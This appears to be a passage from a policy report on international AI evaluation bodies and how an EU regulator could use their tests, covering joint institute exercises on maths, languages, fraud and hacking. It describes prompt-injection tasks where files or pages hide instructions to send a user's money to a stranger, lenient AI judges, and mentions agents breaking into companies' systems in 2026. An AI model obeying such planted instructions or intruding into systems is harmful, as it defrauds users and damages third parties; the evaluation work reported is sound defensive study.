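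The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings in July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" and promises updates through the year. According to IISD, the panel warned that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI.

The Commission could use either review as background for a decision on Annex III. If it wanted to know whether companion chatbots make people lonelier, for example, it could start from studies the experts had already compared. But both bodies only summarise existing research, so neither could tell the Commission whether exam-marking software treats second-language pupils fairly if nobody had studied it.

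### Data and indicators

OECD staff run the organisation's AI Policy Observatory with funding from member governments and help from outside experts. The Observatory hosts the incident monitor that the Commission used in its first review. Its database of AI policies from dozens of countries could be just as useful. Before deciding on tenant-screening software, the Commission could look up which countries already regulate it and ask their authorities what complaints they receive. The OECD's capability indicators are a separate product.

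Stanford University has published the AI Index since 2017. A steering committee of academics and industry experts oversees it, and its outside supporters have included Google and OpenAI. The index mostly collects other people's figures, such as benchmark results, investment totals and survey answers. This makes it convenient for tracking long-term trends, but any faults in the original figures carry over. If a developer tested its own model under favourable conditions, for example, the index may include the inflated score. A regulator should therefore trace a figure to its source before relying on it in a legal decision.

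### The network of institutes

The only one of these efforts that tests models is a network of public institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to DSIT, the British government's technology department. The members appoint and pay their own staff, and they don't all want the same thing from the network. NIST (2026) wrote that its testing centre, CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

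*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) counts three published joint tests, the most recent from July 2025. The network has produced plenty of advice since then, but apparently no new joint results.

The autumn 2024 pilot remains the clearest evidence on whether different institutes get the same result. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The three teams shared their code and output and traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model's reasoning could be. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

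A reading test produced a larger gap, which the teams could not simply correct. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports a score of 82.7 for the American team and 73.3 for the British one. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, while the British had used basic ones. Both results were valid, but the American score is closer to the most the model can do, and the British score to what it does for a user who makes little effort. If a law had set a threshold of 80, only the American result would have put the model above it.

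*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the next exercise, in which Singapore's institute tested the models in ten languages and each institute then had people check the answers in its own language. Running all the tests at one institute removed differences in code, but the people checking the answers still differed.

### Testing agents in nine languages

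The network's largest joint test, published in July 2025, examined AI agents. Every member except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models that the report does not name, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open one (Model B). Each attempted 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The agents' tools were simulated, so no money moved and no private data leaked.

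In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent had to do the job without obeying it. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name, where a good agent would ask which person the user meant. Refusing an innocent task counted as a failure.

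Model A passed 46% of tasks on average, with results from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23%, with results from 14% to 35%. Both did much worse than the models in the earlier language exercise, which only had to answer questions, though the two exercises used different models and tasks. Only Model A did better in English than in other languages.

Two other AI models also marked the results. They disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. One task was to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI judges classified it as harmless. A regulator that relied on automatic marking would often have judged the agents safer than the human markers did.

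Canada's institute graded the Farsi results and found that when the user had no harmful intent, both models had higher pass rates in Farsi than in English, even if someone had planted a hidden instruction. The institute suspected that the models were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, because their tools also failed more often in that language. The higher pass rates may therefore reflect weaker Farsi rather than greater safety. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improves.

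#### Can anyone compare the results?

The scores are too imprecise to rank languages that are close together. Each model attempted each task once per language. With 156 tasks, the margin of error around a score of 46% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54}{156}} \approx 0.08$$

or about eight percentage points in either direction. Translation errors added to the uncertainty, because a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool could make the agent fail.

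The markers also handled unclear cases differently. Some chose a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked them as impossible to judge. The report gives Model A's overall score in English as 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, perhaps because the two institutes differed in this way. If officials can get two scores from one set of tests, a fixed legal threshold would need very exact marking rules.

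Britain led the other part of the exercise, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU AI Office ran the tests with the British and Australian institutes, so an authority with powers over AI companies took part directly. The three members gave two open models 119 hacking exercises from two benchmarks. The testers started from the same settings and then changed one setting at a time.

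Rewording the instructions made no significant difference overall, and doubling the amount of text the models could process hardly helped. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered a lot for one model, whose average score on the easier benchmark fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. (The summary of key findings names the other model as the sensitive one, apparently by mistake.) Two institutes testing the same model at different temperatures could therefore have got very different results.

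The tests also had faults. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Because of such faults, the scores may understate what the two models could do, though more capable models might have worked around them.

Results from different institutes can therefore be compared only if the institutes share their code, settings and marking rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that testers always mark answers in the same way, but lets them vary the instructions to find the most each model can do. It also recommends recording every change and its effect. The guidance does not cover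 how to interpret results.

### Who should do what

It seems sensible for international bodies to supply common tests and shared evidence, and for national regulators to interpret the results and judge the risk under their own law.

Hiring tools, which the guidance mentions, are a good example. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are strong candidates. One tool shortlists 150 people, including 90 of the strong candidates. A more cautious tool shortlists 60, including 54 of the strong candidates. The cautious tool wastes less of the recruiter's time because its list has six weak candidates instead of 60, but it rejects 46 strong candidates instead of ten.

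An international test could report all these numbers in the same way for every product, but it could not determine which error matters more. An employer may worry about the 60 weak candidates, while an official applying Article 7 would look first at the people the tool wrongly rejected. That official would also need to know whether most of them belonged to one ethnic group, which neither set of totals shows.

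For this to work, regulators have to say what they need before anyone designs the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a similar recommendation from France's institute, that testers with limited resources should first settle which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The Commission could do this for each use on its watch list.

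#### Duplication

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Both bodies review published research every year, so their work overlaps considerably. The best argument for keeping both is political, since a government that distrusts a report commissioned by Britain may accept one from the UN.

Duplicate tests are easier to defend than duplicate reviews. Singapore's low maths score in the pilot was probably noticed only because two other institutes ran the same test.

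#### Slow consensus

The two reviews partly avoid this problem because experts control the text and governments do not have to agree on every line. Shared test methods take longer to develop. The network completed its first guidance in July 2026, 20 months after it began. On METR's middle estimate, the length of software tasks that AI can complete grew more than twentyfold in that time. The guidance also doesn't cover tests of agents, the kind of system behind the summer's break-ins. The network plans to cover them next, but a regulator can't wait for every method to be settled. It could adopt a test provisionally and replace it when the network agrees on a better one.

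#### Dependence on a few countries

Adan and colleagues studied who did what in the joint tests and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenyan researchers wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent test, translated material into Kiswahili, marked results and co-wrote the report, but no document shows that Kenya ran a model. Kenya's institute might therefore be unable to repeat the test if Singapore or Britain lost interest. The EU depends on others in a different way, since Adan and colleagues use its AI Office as their example of a body that ran tests designed elsewhere.

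Regulators can more easily check results for open models, because any institute with enough computers can download them. Only a few countries have early access to the strongest closed models, and only as long as developers agree. Other regulators would have to trust results they can't check. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about each test while holding back dangerous details, such as questions about weapons. That would help outsiders judge the method, but not repeat the test.

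Many countries would struggle to use shared evidence even if they had it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a review led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), covers 24 countries' public arrangements up to 31 August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at testing AI and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The review recommends coordinated tests that produce comparable results, and tools that more countries can use. Two of its leaders work in Beijing and the third, Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the EU's Scientific Panel. Experts from China and Europe can evidently agree on the need for common measures, although China does not belong to the network.

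#### Different legal categories

Korea, California and the EU draw up their lists differently, so no international body could usefully label a product "high-risk" for all of them. A shared test avoids this problem if it measures behaviour, such as how often an agent obeys a hidden instruction. Each jurisdiction can then decide whether that behaviour matters under its own law.

Incident counts are harder to share. A "serious incident" under the AI Act requires actual harm, whereas the OECD's monitor also counts hazards. If one country reported 50 cases and another 500, different definitions might explain the entire gap.

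The bigger problem for Annex III is that the institutes' joint exercises covered maths, reading, languages, fraud, data leaks and hacking, but not hiring, credit or exam marking. However, Singapore's institute has published advice on testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions rather than only the model inside it, which is closer to what a regulator of the listed uses needs.

### The proposals of 2026

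Governments proposed several new international arrangements in the second half of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. Most of these proposals concern safety rules or incidents, and none includes a firm plan to measure or forecast capabilities.

Canada wants a Technology Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney raised the idea with other leaders, and *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported in September that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed it with foreign counterparts. The board did not yet exist on 3 December, when *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Solomon wanted something set up very quickly. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which uses information from national authorities to monitor risks to the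 world's financial system. If Canada followed that model, the new board would probably compile other bodies' measurements instead of testing models itself. Canada does not appear to have published a plan for tests or forecasts.

Canada joined France, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, along with developers including OpenAI and Anthropic (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). According to The Next Web, the signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The declaration could lead to more measurement, but each signatory decides when testing is appropriate.

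Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could include capability tests, which Britain's institute could help design. The list does not include forecasts. The compact is still a proposal, and agreement on compulsory tests would be difficult because the G20 includes both the United States and China.

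Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight. The UN panel could supply some of the evidence, but its mandate is to review existing research, so others would have to run the tests. Countries have not agreed to negotiate such a framework. In September, Canada and 19 other countries called at the UN for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

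The EU hopes that American resistance will weaken. Uuk, summarising the Financial Times, reports that the EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The Commission is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, but its president has said that an agreement will take time.

The United States and China have a narrower arrangement. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September, the US announced talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The channel would deal with events that have already happened, so it would not measure or forecast capabilities. It might still give each government early news of an incident at the other's companies. But the two governments would have little reason to publish what they exchange, so regulators elsewhere, such as in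 Brussels or Seoul, might not see it.
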